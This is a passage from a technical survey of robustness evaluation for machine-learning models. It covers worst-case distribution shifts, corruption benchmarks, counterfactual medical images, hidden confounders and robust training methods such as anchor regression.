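Labels stay valid under a mechanism shift because the tester only reweights existing records. If the worst policy leaves more sick patients untested, the calculation still uses real untested sick patients, with their own ages and diagnoses. An adversarial test might instead lower a sick patient's recorded lactate until the model classifies the patient as healthy. This is a fair test if the laboratory sometimes makes errors of that size. But if the altered record is meant to describe a different patient, its label may be wrong, because someone with a much lower lactate level might not be sick.

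### When corruption and adversarial tests are useful

Corruption tests suit models whose inputs pass through imperfect equipment. A camera on a moving vehicle will produce blurred pictures, and the tester needs to know how many more mistakes the model makes on them. Ideally, each corruption would be weighted by how often it occurs in use. ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruptions equal weight, so a tester who knows that fog is common and pixelation rare should look at the score for each corruption.

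The overall score can also improve because a network is more accurate in general, even if it is no more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50's error on corrupted images was on average 77% of that of AlexNet, an older network. Its error on clean images was 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so it had improved more on clean images than on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report how much each network's error rises when the images are corrupted.

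ImageNet-C has become less informative as training data have grown. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scale training sets already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. A model may therefore score well because it has seen these corruptions before, not because it can handle unfamiliar ones. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Among nine models trained on the same web data, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on the new benchmark, compared with about 10 on older ones.

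Which benchmark is better depends on the purpose of the test. If the goal is to find out whether a model copes with blur, it doesn't matter if the model learned to do so in training. The unfamiliar distortions are better for estimating how a model might handle damage that nobody has thought of, although distortions such as mosaics are unlikely to come from a camera.

Adversarial tests are most useful when somebody has a reason to deceive the model and can alter its inputs, for example when a person rewords an insurance claim to get past a fraud detector. If nobody is trying to cause errors, the adversarial error rate is a poor forecast of the error rate in use, because accidental damage is very unlikely to take exactly the form that fools the model.

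Passing one kind of test is also weak evidence that a model would pass the others. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Similarly, the toy rule ignores patients' ages and laboratory values, so it would pass any test that adds errors to them, but it would still fail at a hospital with a different testing policy.

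### Why random shifts miss most of the damage

A simple alternative to searching for the worst mechanism shift is to draw many shifts at random and report the most damaging. This works well in the toy hospital, which has two parameters, but badly in the face study, which has 31. All 400 random shifts in the face study did less damage than the one from the quadratic search.

For a small shift of length λ, the change in loss is approximately

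$$\delta^\top g = \lambda\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where g is the shift gradient and θ is the angle between it and δ. The worst shift points along g, so its cosine is 1. For a random direction in n dimensions, √n·cos θ behaves almost like a standard normal variable when n is large, as *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019) shows. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so

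$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos\theta| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{31\pi}} \approx 0.14 \quad \text{for } n = 31$$

On average, then, a random shift has an effect about 14% as large as the worst shift's. (The 18% mentioned earlier is the root mean square of the same quantity, which gives more weight to large values.) The cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, so half of random directions improve the model's performance.

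In the rough calculation for the face study, the worst shift of length 2 reduced accuracy by about 4.4 percentage points. A random shift of that length would change accuracy by about 0.6 points on average, up or down. If a tester measured accuracy on 1,000 new faces, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so most random shifts would seem to have no effect.

Drawing more random shifts improves the search only slowly. With 31 parameters, the most damaging of 400 random shifts typically does about half as much damage as the worst possible shift. Only about one random shift in 800 billion does at least 90% as much.

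Even a very limited search is more efficient than random testing. Fawzi and colleagues studied this for changes to inputs. If a classifier is linear or nearly so, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the adversarial perturbation to change a prediction, where d is the number of input values. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, that is several hundred times as long. But if the tester picks m random directions and searches for the worst combination of them, the factor falls to √(d/m), which is 10 when m is 1% of d.

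The same geometry applies to mechanism shifts. A tester who picks 8 random directions out of 31, then finds the worst combination of those 8, can expect about √(8/31), or 51%, of the maximum damage. That is about as much as the best of 400 random draws causes.

Averaging the results of random shifts is even less informative about the worst case, because the slopes cancel. Under the quadratic approximation, the average change in loss is

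$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures on the diagonal of the shift Hessian. In the toy hospital this comes to 2.3 points at length 1, compared with about 16 for the worst shift. The average would be the same for a model with the same curvatures and a much steeper slope. The upward curvature also means that slightly fewer than half of the directions, about 45%, improve the toy rule at this length.

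Random shifts are still useful for forecasting how a model is likely to perform, if they vary as much as past differences between hospitals did and in the same combinations. The search is used to find out how badly the model could perform.

### Predicting the effect of a new scanner

None of the tests so far can show how a classifier would handle X-rays from a different scanner. Corruptions can imitate a change in contrast but may not resemble the real difference between two scanners. Stammel and colleagues therefore used the causal generative model described earlier. It converts an X-ray into hidden variables meant to capture the patient's anatomy, changes the label for scanner or recorded sex, and generates a new image from the variables and the changed label.

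The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 images, and the task was to detect pneumonia. The researchers trained three kinds of network, each from three random starting points, on images from only one scanner manufacturer (Philips or IDC) or from patients of only one recorded sex. This gave 18 classifiers for the scanner shift and 18 for the sex shift. For mammograms, they trained nine classifiers to judge breast density on images from one scanner and tested each on images from three others.

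The real X-rays used to check the predictions had the same mix of ages and pneumonia cases as the original test set, and the real mammograms had the same mix of breast densities. This makes it easier to attribute a change in performance to how the images look, but moving a model to another hospital would also change the patient mix.

As a baseline, the researchers applied classical changes to five properties: gamma (a measure of tone), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. The table shows how closely each method's predictions followed the real changes. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

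| Shift | Correlation, redrawn images | Correlation, best classical change | Kendall's τ, redrawn images | Kendall's τ, best classical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Mammogram scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower |

The classical changes failed partly because they are the same for every target scanner. Classifiers trained on IDC images did worse on Philips images, while those trained on Philips images did better on IDC images. Testers can't predict such an improvement by blurring or brightening images, but with the redrawn images they correctly predicted the direction of the change in performance every time.

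Predictions of the size of the change in performance were less consistent. For X-rays from Philips scanners, predictions from the redrawn images had a typical error of 0.017 on a performance scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.041 for the best classical image change. For the IDC scanner, blurring did just as well (0.031 against 0.032). The redrawn images understated the drop most for mammograms from the 2000D scanner, where their typical error of 0.031 was only slightly below the 0.033 of a simple gamma correction.

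The correlations also look stronger than the evidence justifies. Results from the same kind of network or the same test images aren't independent, and the 27 mammogram results come from only nine classifiers, so Stammel and colleagues report no significance tests. The measured changes are also noisy because the real comparison images from Philips scanners included only 121 cases of pneumonia.

The low τ for the X-ray scanner shift points to another limitation. The 18 results form 153 pairs, and in 81 of them one classifier moved to Philips images and the other to IDC images. If every classifier got worse on Philips images and better on IDC images, as the averages suggest, the redrawn images must have ordered all 81 pairs correctly. But a τ of 0.49 means that correctly ordered pairs outnumbered incorrectly ordered ones by only 75, so the ranking would have been no better than chance among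 the other 72 pairs, where both classifiers moved to the same scanner. The redrawn images therefore predicted the general effect of changing scanners, but perhaps not which classifier would handle the change best.

The study doesn't search for the worst shift, but when only the hospital's scanner can change, a tester can simply try each one. A search becomes more important when many attributes can change together.

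The generator learned from images of the target scanners without their diagnoses, so the method suits a developer who has unlabelled images from a new scanner. Newer generators may need fewer images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing and Rasal, 2026) adapts a generator trained on other data. It reports that this takes relatively little data and that the resulting X-rays can reveal when a classifier relies on a shortcut.

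### Searching over visible attributes

Other tests use image generators to vary features that people can name, such as weather or style. They fall between adversarial tests, which change pixels without regard to meaning, and mechanism shifts, which change how often each kind of image occurs.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tests image classifiers on changes whose severity varies gradually. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps, to add 14 kinds of change, including snow, fog and cartoon style, to pictures of ImageNet objects. For each picture, it records the *failure point*, the lowest severity at which the classifier mislabels the picture. Finding this point resembles searching for the smallest damaging shift, but the search here follows one chosen direction and covers one image at a time.

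The best model can depend on how severe the shift is. ViT, a standard network, lost less accuracy than its rivals when the pictures looked slightly like paintings, but did worse when the effect was strong. A tester who tried only one severity could therefore pick the wrong model.

Strong changes also make the labels less certain. Many classifiers failed abruptly at one level of cartoon style, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have predicted "comic book", an ImageNet class. That label is arguably partly correct for a cartoon of a dog.

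The generator may also lose the object, so the researchers filter out images that no longer show the right class. This filtering can introduce bias. An earlier kind of filter, which checks whether an image matches a written description, removed 36% of the valid images. Many of these were hard for the classifier, so removing them made the classifier look more robust. The new filter removed 12% of the valid images, and human judges later found that about 1% of the remaining images showed the wrong class. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) also filters its edited images, using a second segmentation model to exclude unsuitable regions. This could introduce the same bias if the second model performs poorly on the same images as the model under test.

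Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with real photographs of snow, rain and fog. A classifier's accuracy stayed at about 95% under mild generated weather and fell under stronger weather, but remained higher than on the real photographs. They attribute the gap to other differences in the photographs, such as image size and quality. The generated weather may also obscure the objects less.

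Some methods use the model's predictions to guide the search. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, search the latent codes from which a GAN generates images. They mix the codes of different images and use a binary search to find images near the point where the classifier's prediction changes. This found more faults than random exploration, and the images were more varied and more often valid.

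A changed answer can be correct, however. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves an image's latent code towards examples of other classes, and treats a changed prediction as a warning instead of a definite error. If the tester moves a handwritten 3 far enough towards an 8, the classifier is right to change its answer.

Results from searches over named attributes are easier to discuss. *HiBug2* (2025) prompts an AI model to suggest combinations of attributes that could make one class look like another. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) edits pictures and checks how each edit changes the classifier's confidence. A tester could use such methods to decide which attributes to include in the causal graph before searching for a mechanism shift.

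These methods don't account for how common the difficult images will be. Suppose a classifier gets 60% of bald older women wrong and 8% of everyone else, and bald older women make up 1% of the population. Doubling their share would raise the overall error by only about half a point. Once an attribute search has found a weakness like this, a mechanism shift can be used to measure how much it affects overall performance under a plausible change.

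The number of combinations is another obstacle. *FailureAtlas* (2025) limits descriptions to an object with at most two attributes, which still leaves about 7.36 million possibilities. It tests the image generator itself, looking for descriptions that the generator draws incorrectly. Anyone who uses a generator to test a classifier has to worry about the same failures.

### Averages and worst cases for each patient

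In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) apply several interventions to every image and compare ways of summarizing the results. They redraw each chest X-ray 16 times, showing the patient as a man and as a woman at each of eight ages from 20 to 90, while trying to preserve everything else about the patient. They then test classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs.

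To see whether their measures could detect a known bias, they added a fixed amount to the log-odds of disease for female patients. The table shows the average cross-entropy loss:

| Amount added for female patients | Original images | Average over the 16 versions | Worst version for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.594 | 1.852 |
| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 | 1.845 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 | 1.962 |
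| 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 | 1.997 |

The loss on the original images hardly changed until the bias was large, while the average loss over the redrawn images rose at every step. The worst-case loss tracked the bias less reliably and fell slightly at the first step. Ibrahim and colleagues also biased classifiers through their training data, which gave nine steps of increasing bias in all. Over three repetitions, the average loss rose in a mean of 8.66 of the nine steps, the worst-case loss in 7.33, and the loss on the original images in 6.33.

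The worst-case loss takes each patient's maximum loss before averaging, as an adversarial test does. Each patient gets whichever age and sex the classifier handles worst, so one patient might become an 80-year-old man and the next a 20-year-old woman. No ordinary change in a hospital's population would match patients to their worst ages and sexes. To get closer to a mechanism shift, the tester could average the loss over all patients for each of the 16 combinations of age and sex, then take the highest average.

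The table also shows why the generator needs its own tests. Even with no added bias, the loss rose from 0.444 on the original images to 0.594 on the redrawn ones. The classifier may rely on signs of age and sex, or the redrawing may have blurred the signs of disease. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes three common checks on such generators: whether redrawing an image with its attributes unchanged reproduces it, whether reversing a change restores the original, and whether the intended attribute changes. A tester can extend the first check to the classifier by redrawing every X-ray with the patient's own age and sex and measuring the loss again. If the loss still rises, the redrawing itself is the cause, because age and sex have not changed.

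## Hidden variables, wrong graphs and unseen cases

Reweighting real records avoids the problems of generated images, but the result describes a real testing policy only under certain assumptions. The records must include whatever influences both the decision to order a test and what follows from it, and they must cover every kind of patient the new hospital will treat. The evaluator must also know which variables come before that decision, and the stress test must include the mechanisms that will actually change.

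### When severity is missing from the records

Suppose half of a hospital's sick patients have severe disease and the other half mild. Clinicians test 90% of the severe patients and 50% of the mild ones. Among those tested, the test detects the disease in 95% of the severe patients and 60% of the mild ones. Nobody records severity. A model predicts "sick" whenever the test is positive, and someone stress-testing the model wants to know what share of sick patients it would catch if the hospital tested everyone.

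| Sick patients | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Tested now | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Detected now | 855 | 300 | 1,155 |
| Detected if everyone is tested | 950 | 600 | 1,550 |

Reweighting on disease alone gives each tested patient a weight of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and each untested patient a weight of zero. It predicts a detection rate of 1,155/1,400, or 82.5%, but the true rate would be 1,550/2,000, or 77.5%. The model would therefore miss 29% more patients than predicted.

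The prediction is wrong because 64% of the tested patients are severe, and reweighting assigns that same share to the whole sick population. The earlier example, in which a testing policy seemed to make patients older, had the same fault, but the tester could catch it by checking the ages. Here the tester has nothing to check, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

The tester would be too optimistic about a hospital that tests more, but too pessimistic about one that tests less. For example, if clinicians cut every sick patient's odds of being tested by a factor of nine, they test 50% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. The test then detects the disease in 89% of the sick patients who are tested, which is better than the predicted 82.5%.

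A hidden common cause can also change the relation between an input X and an outcome Y when the mechanism of Y stays the same. In an example from *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), when X is 1, Y has about a 6% chance of being 1 in one population and 34% in another. A small model from *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) reproduces both figures. In both populations, a hidden variable H is 1 in 95% of cases, and Y is 1 if X and H differ and 0 if they agree, apart from a 5% chance of the opposite. In the first population, X copies H 80% of the time and reverses it otherwise. When X is 1, H is nearly always 1 too, so Y is rarely 1. In the second, X reverses H 90% of the time, so H is 0 in about a third of the cases where X is 1, and Y is 1 much more often.

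### What the tester has to adjust for

Subbaswamy and colleagues require Z to account for any common causes of W and its effects before a shift in P(W | Z) can be read as a change of policy. Meeting this condition would prevent the error in the severity example. When W is the decision to order a test, patients with the same Z who get the test must resemble those who don't in everything else that affects the result or any other consequence of the order.

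Disease and severity together meet this condition. Each tested severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each tested mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.5, or 2. The reweighted population then has 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients, and the predicted detection rate is the correct 77.5%.

The tester doesn't need data on every cause of test ordering. If some clinicians order more tests than others and patients see them at random, the clinician's identity can be left out. Severity can also be left out if clinicians judge it only from vital signs that are in the records, because patients with the same vital signs then have the same chance of a test. But the condition fails if clinicians also notice that a patient looks unwell and don't write it down. The tester can't detect this from the records, so they have to ask clinicians what they look at.

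Subbaswamy and colleagues formalize the causal reading in their appendix. If there are no hidden common causes, the tester can condition on every variable that W does not affect, and a shift in P(W | Z) then corresponds to a change in W's mechanism. A second proposition allows hidden common causes and has the tester condition on W's *Markov blanket*, a set of variables read off the graph. In the severity example, the only member of this set that comes before the test order is disease status. A shift in P(O | Y) corresponds to some real policy, as the proposition requires, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that P(L | O, Y) stays fixed under that policy. Here it changes because severity also affects the result, so the tester also needs the adjustment condition.

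### Missing and reversed arrows

Some mistakes in the graph are harmless because the tester models only the mechanisms that shift. If only test ordering shifts, the graph can omit an arrow from age to the test result, as long as its list of the causes of ordering is adequate.

A missing arrow into the test order is more serious, since the robustness set may then contain distributions that no testing policy could produce. When in doubt, the tester should usually include a variable that comes before the order. If the variable has no influence on ordering, the estimated testing rates won't vary with it, apart from sampling noise. An exception is a recorded variable with two hidden causes, one that influences ordering and another that influences the result. Conditioning on that variable creates an association between the two causes and can introduce the bias the tester wanted to remove.

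An arrow in the graph can also point the wrong way. Suppose a hospital records a disease only when a test confirms it, so ordering a test affects the recorded disease status. Clinicians order tests more or less arbitrarily for 30% of patients, and 40% of those tests are positive. Someone stress-testing the model who draws the arrow from disease to test order will hold the recorded disease rate fixed when testing changes. The table shows the toy rule's error against recorded disease status.

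| | Tested | Recorded as sick | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| Testing doubles, correct graph | 60% | 24% | 36% |
| Testing doubles, reversed arrow | 60% | 12% | 48% |
| Testing halves, correct graph | 15% | 6% | 9% |
| Testing halves, reversed arrow | 15% | 12% | 3% |

The reversed arrow makes the rule look too fragile when testing increases and too robust when testing decreases. We can't determine the arrow's direction from the joint distribution, because P(Y) P(O | Y) and P(O) P(Y | O) are equal. It may help to check timestamps or ask how the hospital assigns the diagnosis.

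A tester who can't decide between graphs can run the search under each. The choice matters little if the worst-case losses are similar. If they differ, the tester knows which arrow to ask clinicians about and can report the highest loss in the meantime. The tester should set the limits in terms of testing rates, because the same limit on δ can allow different policies under different graphs.

Four variables allow 543 possible graphs, but the tester needs to compare only those that differ on the causes of the shifting mechanisms. Comparing graphs helps only if at least one candidate is adequate. In the severity example, every graph that uses only recorded variables omits severity, so agreement among them would not be reassuring.

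### Bounding the effect of a hidden cause

If the tester can't measure a hidden cause, a *sensitivity analysis* can show how much it would matter. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, study cases where the outcome is known only for people whom somebody selected, such as patients whom a doctor tested or applicants who received a loan. Applied to the severity example, their formula becomes

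$$d = m + u\,c$$

where d is the detection rate if everyone is tested, m is the rate among patients tested now, u is the untested share, and c is how much higher the rate would be among the untested than among the tested. With the true values, d = 0.825 + 0.3 × (−0.167) = 0.775.

The tester doesn't know c but can assume a range for it. If the test would work no better on the untested patients, and at most 20 percentage points worse, d is between 76.5% and 82.5%. Without any assumption about c, d could be anywhere from 58% to 88%.

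Variation in past testing can narrow the range. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of differences between shifts or days of the week. Suppose that on quiet days clinicians test 98% of severe patients and 92% of mild ones. They detect 74% of all sick patients and leave 5% of sick patients untested, so testing everyone would detect between 74% and 79%. This rules out the false 82.5% without any record of severity. The calculation assumes that patients who arrive on quiet days are as sick as everyone else, and that the test works equally well on those days.

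Keeping the shift small also limits the error that a hidden cause can introduce. A testing policy can affect a model's prediction only for patients whose test orders change. If testing of the sick rises from 70% to 80% and nobody loses a test, the share of sick patients detected can't change by more than 10 points, whatever the hidden cause. In the severity example, raising every sick patient's odds of being tested by the same factor, until 80% are tested, would detect 64.5% of all sick patients, while reweighting on disease alone predicts 66%. That gap is 1.5 points, compared with 5 when the hospital tests everyone. The limit is weaker if clinicians also take tests away from some patients, because the change in the overall rate then understates how many orders changed.

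Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, consider a new population with known inputs but unknown outcomes. Analysts often assume that people with the same inputs have the same risk in the original and new populations, but they can't test this without outcomes from the new one. The paper's method relaxes the assumption with a parameter η. For a yes/no outcome, the method adds η to everyone's log-odds of disease given the inputs, and the tester estimates the model's loss over a range of η based on plausible disease rates in the new population. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) uses a known disease rate in a similar way to estimate how well a test detects disease in a new population.

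This works well for some testing policies. Under the toy hospital's policy of fewer tests for everyone, clinicians test 31% of patients, and half of all patients are sick. With η = 0, the calculation gives a disease rate of 41% and an error of 26.9% for the rule. Setting η to 0.43 raises the disease rate to 50% and the error to 31%, which are both correct. But if clinicians test half of the sick and half of the healthy, the overall testing and disease rates are the same as at the original hospital, so the tester would conclude that η is zero and predict an error of 26.9%. The true error is 50%. A single η for all patients can't represent a policy that raises the risk among untested patients and lowers it among tested ones.

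Other researchers combine hidden causes with a search for the worst case:

- *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) assumes that a hidden variable has a bounded effect, and derives an upper bound on the worst-case loss when the mix of inputs shifts. The bound is conservative, so it may exceed the true worst case.
- Jalaldoust and colleagues start from a graph that can include hidden common causes and look for the highest loss among all causal models that fit both the graph and the data. They make no assumption about the form of the mechanisms. A mechanism that differs from those in all the available populations can change arbitrarily, so the bounds may be wide.
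- *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* also takes the highest loss over all models consistent with the data, but derives its results for linear models. It found that the ranking of robust training methods can change drastically when the data don't determine the worst-case loss.

None of these directly handles limited log-odds shifts in a chosen mechanism, so the simple bounds above are easier to apply when testing such shifts.

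### Patients and images that the data leave out

Reweighting can't create records, so a stress test can't show how a model handles cases that never occur in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency-department records to predict performance in an intensive care unit, where events can occur that never happen in an emergency department. The quadratic approximation has the same limit, because the tester estimates it from the same records.

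The tester can still calculate how much the missing cases might affect the error rate. Suppose 20% of intensive-care patients have conditions that the emergency department never sees, and the model is wrong for 10% of the remaining patients. Its overall error in intensive care could be anywhere from 8%, if it is right about every unseen case, to 28%, if it is wrong about all of them. To narrow that range, the tester needs records from intensive care.

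A case can also be possible but absent from the sample. If 1,000 records contain no patients of some kind, such patients could still make up as much as about 0.3% of the population, using the usual 95% upper limit. Raising their log-odds by 2 would increase that to 2.2%, but the reweighted estimate would still leave them out, and its standard error would not reflect the omission. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that checking whether the data cover every kind of patient is possible in principle but difficult when there are many variables.

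Images raise a related problem, because the shifts that Thams and colleagues define can't change the mix of images that share the same attributes. Suppose that 90% of the people labelled as wearing eyeglasses have clear lenses and 10% have sunglasses. If a classifier is wrong for 10% of those with clear lenses and 40% of those with sunglasses, its error on the whole group is 13%. In a sunnier place, half of the group might wear sunglasses, which would raise the error to 25%. A shift in the eyeglasses attribute changes the size of the group but not the share wearing sunglasses, so the group's error stays at 13%.

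The tester could solve this by recording the type of lens and shifting it like any other attribute. But recording the camera wouldn't help if every photograph came from the same one, because there would be no images from another camera to reweight. The tester would have to collect or generate some.

### Does a good score create false confidence?

A model can pass a stress test because it is robust or because the tester left out the mechanism that matters. For example, if the stress test varies only hospitals' testing practices, a model that uses age alone will look perfectly robust, even if it would fail at a hospital where the disease is much more common among the young.

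Leaving out a mechanism can only make the true worst case look better. If the robustness set 𝒫 is part of a larger set 𝒫′, then

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}'}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]$$

Searching on noisy estimates tends to push the reported figure up, but a tester can't count on that to offset the omission.

Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts miss important real-world changes, the worst-case loss may be "overly optimistic and misleading". They also say that a low worst-case loss can build confidence before a model is deployed. That confidence should extend only to the mechanisms that the tester allowed to change, within the limits chosen for them.

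This objection applies even more strongly to ordinary evaluation, which doesn't let any mechanism change. Because the robustness set includes the original distribution, the true worst-case loss is never lower than the ordinary loss. But people expect less from an ordinary accuracy figure, whereas "worst case" sounds like a guarantee. A report should therefore list the mechanisms that stayed fixed next to the worst-case loss. The objection applies less to a bad score. If a plausible change in testing doubles a model's error, the model still has that weakness when more mechanisms are added to the search.

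Testing the model in more populations doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a simulated example by Jalaldoust and colleagues, a classifier had an error of 1% in one population, 4% in a second and 49% in a third. One of its inputs was unreliable 1% of the time in the first population, 2% in the second and 50% in the third. A tester who used the first two populations to limit the size of the shift would have set the limit far too low to cover the third.

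Finally, a model can perform well under every plausible shift and still be unacceptable for other reasons. Thams and colleagues give the example of a medical imaging model that implicitly depends on a patient's race. That dependence may be unethical even if small shifts hardly affect accuracy.

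## Using worst-case shifts to train, choose and monitor models

Once a tester has found a damaging shift, the developer can try to train a model that copes with it. Retraining on the worst distribution alone is risky, because the new model may simply have a different weakness. If a developer retrained the toy rule for a hospital that tests only its healthy patients, the new rule would treat a test order as a sign of health and would be wrong about 73% of the patients at the original hospital. The developer therefore has to minimize the highest loss over the whole robustness set:

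$$\min_f \; \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

In general, this means searching for the worst shift again each time the model changes. In some linear models, however, a simple formula gives the worst case without a search.

### An exact formula in linear models

Suppose that every relation among the variables is linear, and that a model predicts Y as bX, where b is a number. Let A be a variable without causes in the graph, and suppose that its mean may shift by δ. If all the variables average zero in the original data, we can write the prediction error as

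$$R = Y - bX = w_b A + U$$

where U contains everything in the error that is unrelated to A. Moving the mean of A by δ moves every error by w_bδ, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[R^2] = \mathbb{E}[R^2] + w_b^2\,\delta^2$$

The loss is quadratic in δ, so the second-order approximation is exact for shifts of any size. If δ can be at most λ in either direction, the worst-case loss is E[R²] + w_b²λ². The developer can estimate w_b by regressing the model's errors on A, without knowing the rest of the graph, even if hidden variables influence both X and Y.

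Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use this fact to train models. Their method splits each error into the part that A predicts, P_A R = w_b A, and the rest. It then chooses the b that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - P_A R)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A R)^2\big]$$

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes errors that vary with A, and γ = 1 + λ²/E[A²] gives the worst-case loss above. To fit the model, the developer multiplies the part of X and Y that A predicts by √γ, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs an ordinary regression. The worst-case formula holds for every b, so a tester can also use it to compare existing linear models.

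### What robustness costs when shifts are small

An example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues has a hidden variable H that affects both the input and the outcome:

$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}$$

Here A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the two noise terms have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising X by 1 causes Y to rise by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. But a high X is also a sign of a high H, so ordinary least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67. The table shows the mean squared error of three models when the mean of A shifts. (The original example sets A to a fixed value instead, which changes the numbers slightly but not the pattern.)

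| Model | b | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.67 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Anchor regression for shifts up to 2 | 1.29 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient is *invariant*, meaning that its error stays the same however far A shifts. It is also the limit of anchor regression as γ goes to infinity, at least in this example. But its error on the original data is 36% higher than that of least squares, because it doesn't use the information X contains about H. Least squares is better for shifts smaller than about 1.7, and anchor regression is better for shifts up to about 3.3. The causal coefficient is therefore a poor choice for a developer who expects only small shifts.

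The toy hospital involves the same trade-off. A predictor that ignores test orders has no other information, so it is wrong for half the patients under any testing policy. When the log-odds can shift separately for sick and healthy patients, the rule that uses test orders does better under every policy whose shift is shorter than 1.41. A developer has a reason to discard the test order only if they consider larger shifts plausible and those shifts weaken its link with disease.

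Invariance to one kind of shift can also make a model worse under another. If the mean of H shifts by 2 in the linear example, the causal coefficient's error rises from 5 to 21, while the error of least squares rises from 3.7 to 10.8. Anchor regression also does worse than least squares, with an error of 15.9. Its penalty protects only against shifts in directions in which A moved the other variables in the training data, and A never moved H. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore allow A to influence hidden variables or the outcome as well as the inputs. The method may then not recover a causal effect, but its guarantee for predictions still holds.

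### When the shifting variable is measured badly

The developer may not have a clean record of A. For example, a survey may give only a rough measure of patients' incomes. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, study linear models where the developer cannot observe A directly but has noisy measurements of it, called *proxies*.

With one proxy, the same method protects against smaller shifts than the developer intended. Suppose A and the measurement noise each have a variance of 1. The proxy then captures only half the variation in the model's errors that A could explain, so the penalty is half as large as it should be. With γ = 5, the method would protect against shifts in A of up to 2 if the developer could observe A, but only up to 1.41 with the proxy. The developer generally can't correct for this, because one proxy isn't enough to estimate the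 noise.

A second proxy solves the problem if its noise is unrelated to the first proxy's noise and to everything else. If W₁ and W₂ are the two measurements, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,W_1]\;\mathbb{E}[R\,W_2]}{\mathbb{E}[W_1W_2]} = w_b^2\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]$$

The noise averages out of all three products, leaving exactly the penalty the developer would have computed from A itself. This wouldn't work if both measurements came from the same faulty survey, because their errors would be related. Oberst and colleagues also adapt the method to cases where the developer knows something about the coming shift, such as its likely direction.

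### Training from a single population

A developer may have no variable that could serve as A and no data from different places. In that case, *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) creates artificial populations by reweighting one dataset according to the model's predictions.

They assume that the outcome is a causal function of some inputs plus noise, and that the noise is unrelated to the value of that function. The causal function's average squared error is then the same whether its prediction is high or low, so giving more weight to patients with high predictions, or to those with low ones, does not change it.

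Other models often fail this check. Suppose a model's average squared error is 1 for the half of the records with the lowest predictions and 3 for the other half. Keeping only the records with low predictions would cut its average error from 2 to 1. For a model g with error R = Y − g(X), the method measures such differences with

$$\mathcal{T}(g) = \int \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R^2\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le s\}\big] - \mathbb{E}[R^2]\,P(g(X)\le s)\Big)^2 dP_g(s)$$

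The indicator **1** equals 1 for records with predictions of at most s and 0 for the others. For each threshold s, the formula takes the difference between the squared error these records contribute and what they would contribute if errors were equally large everywhere. It then squares this difference and averages it over thresholds drawn from P_g, the distribution of the model's predictions. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of this penalty, so the developer can again trade accuracy on the original data for robustness.

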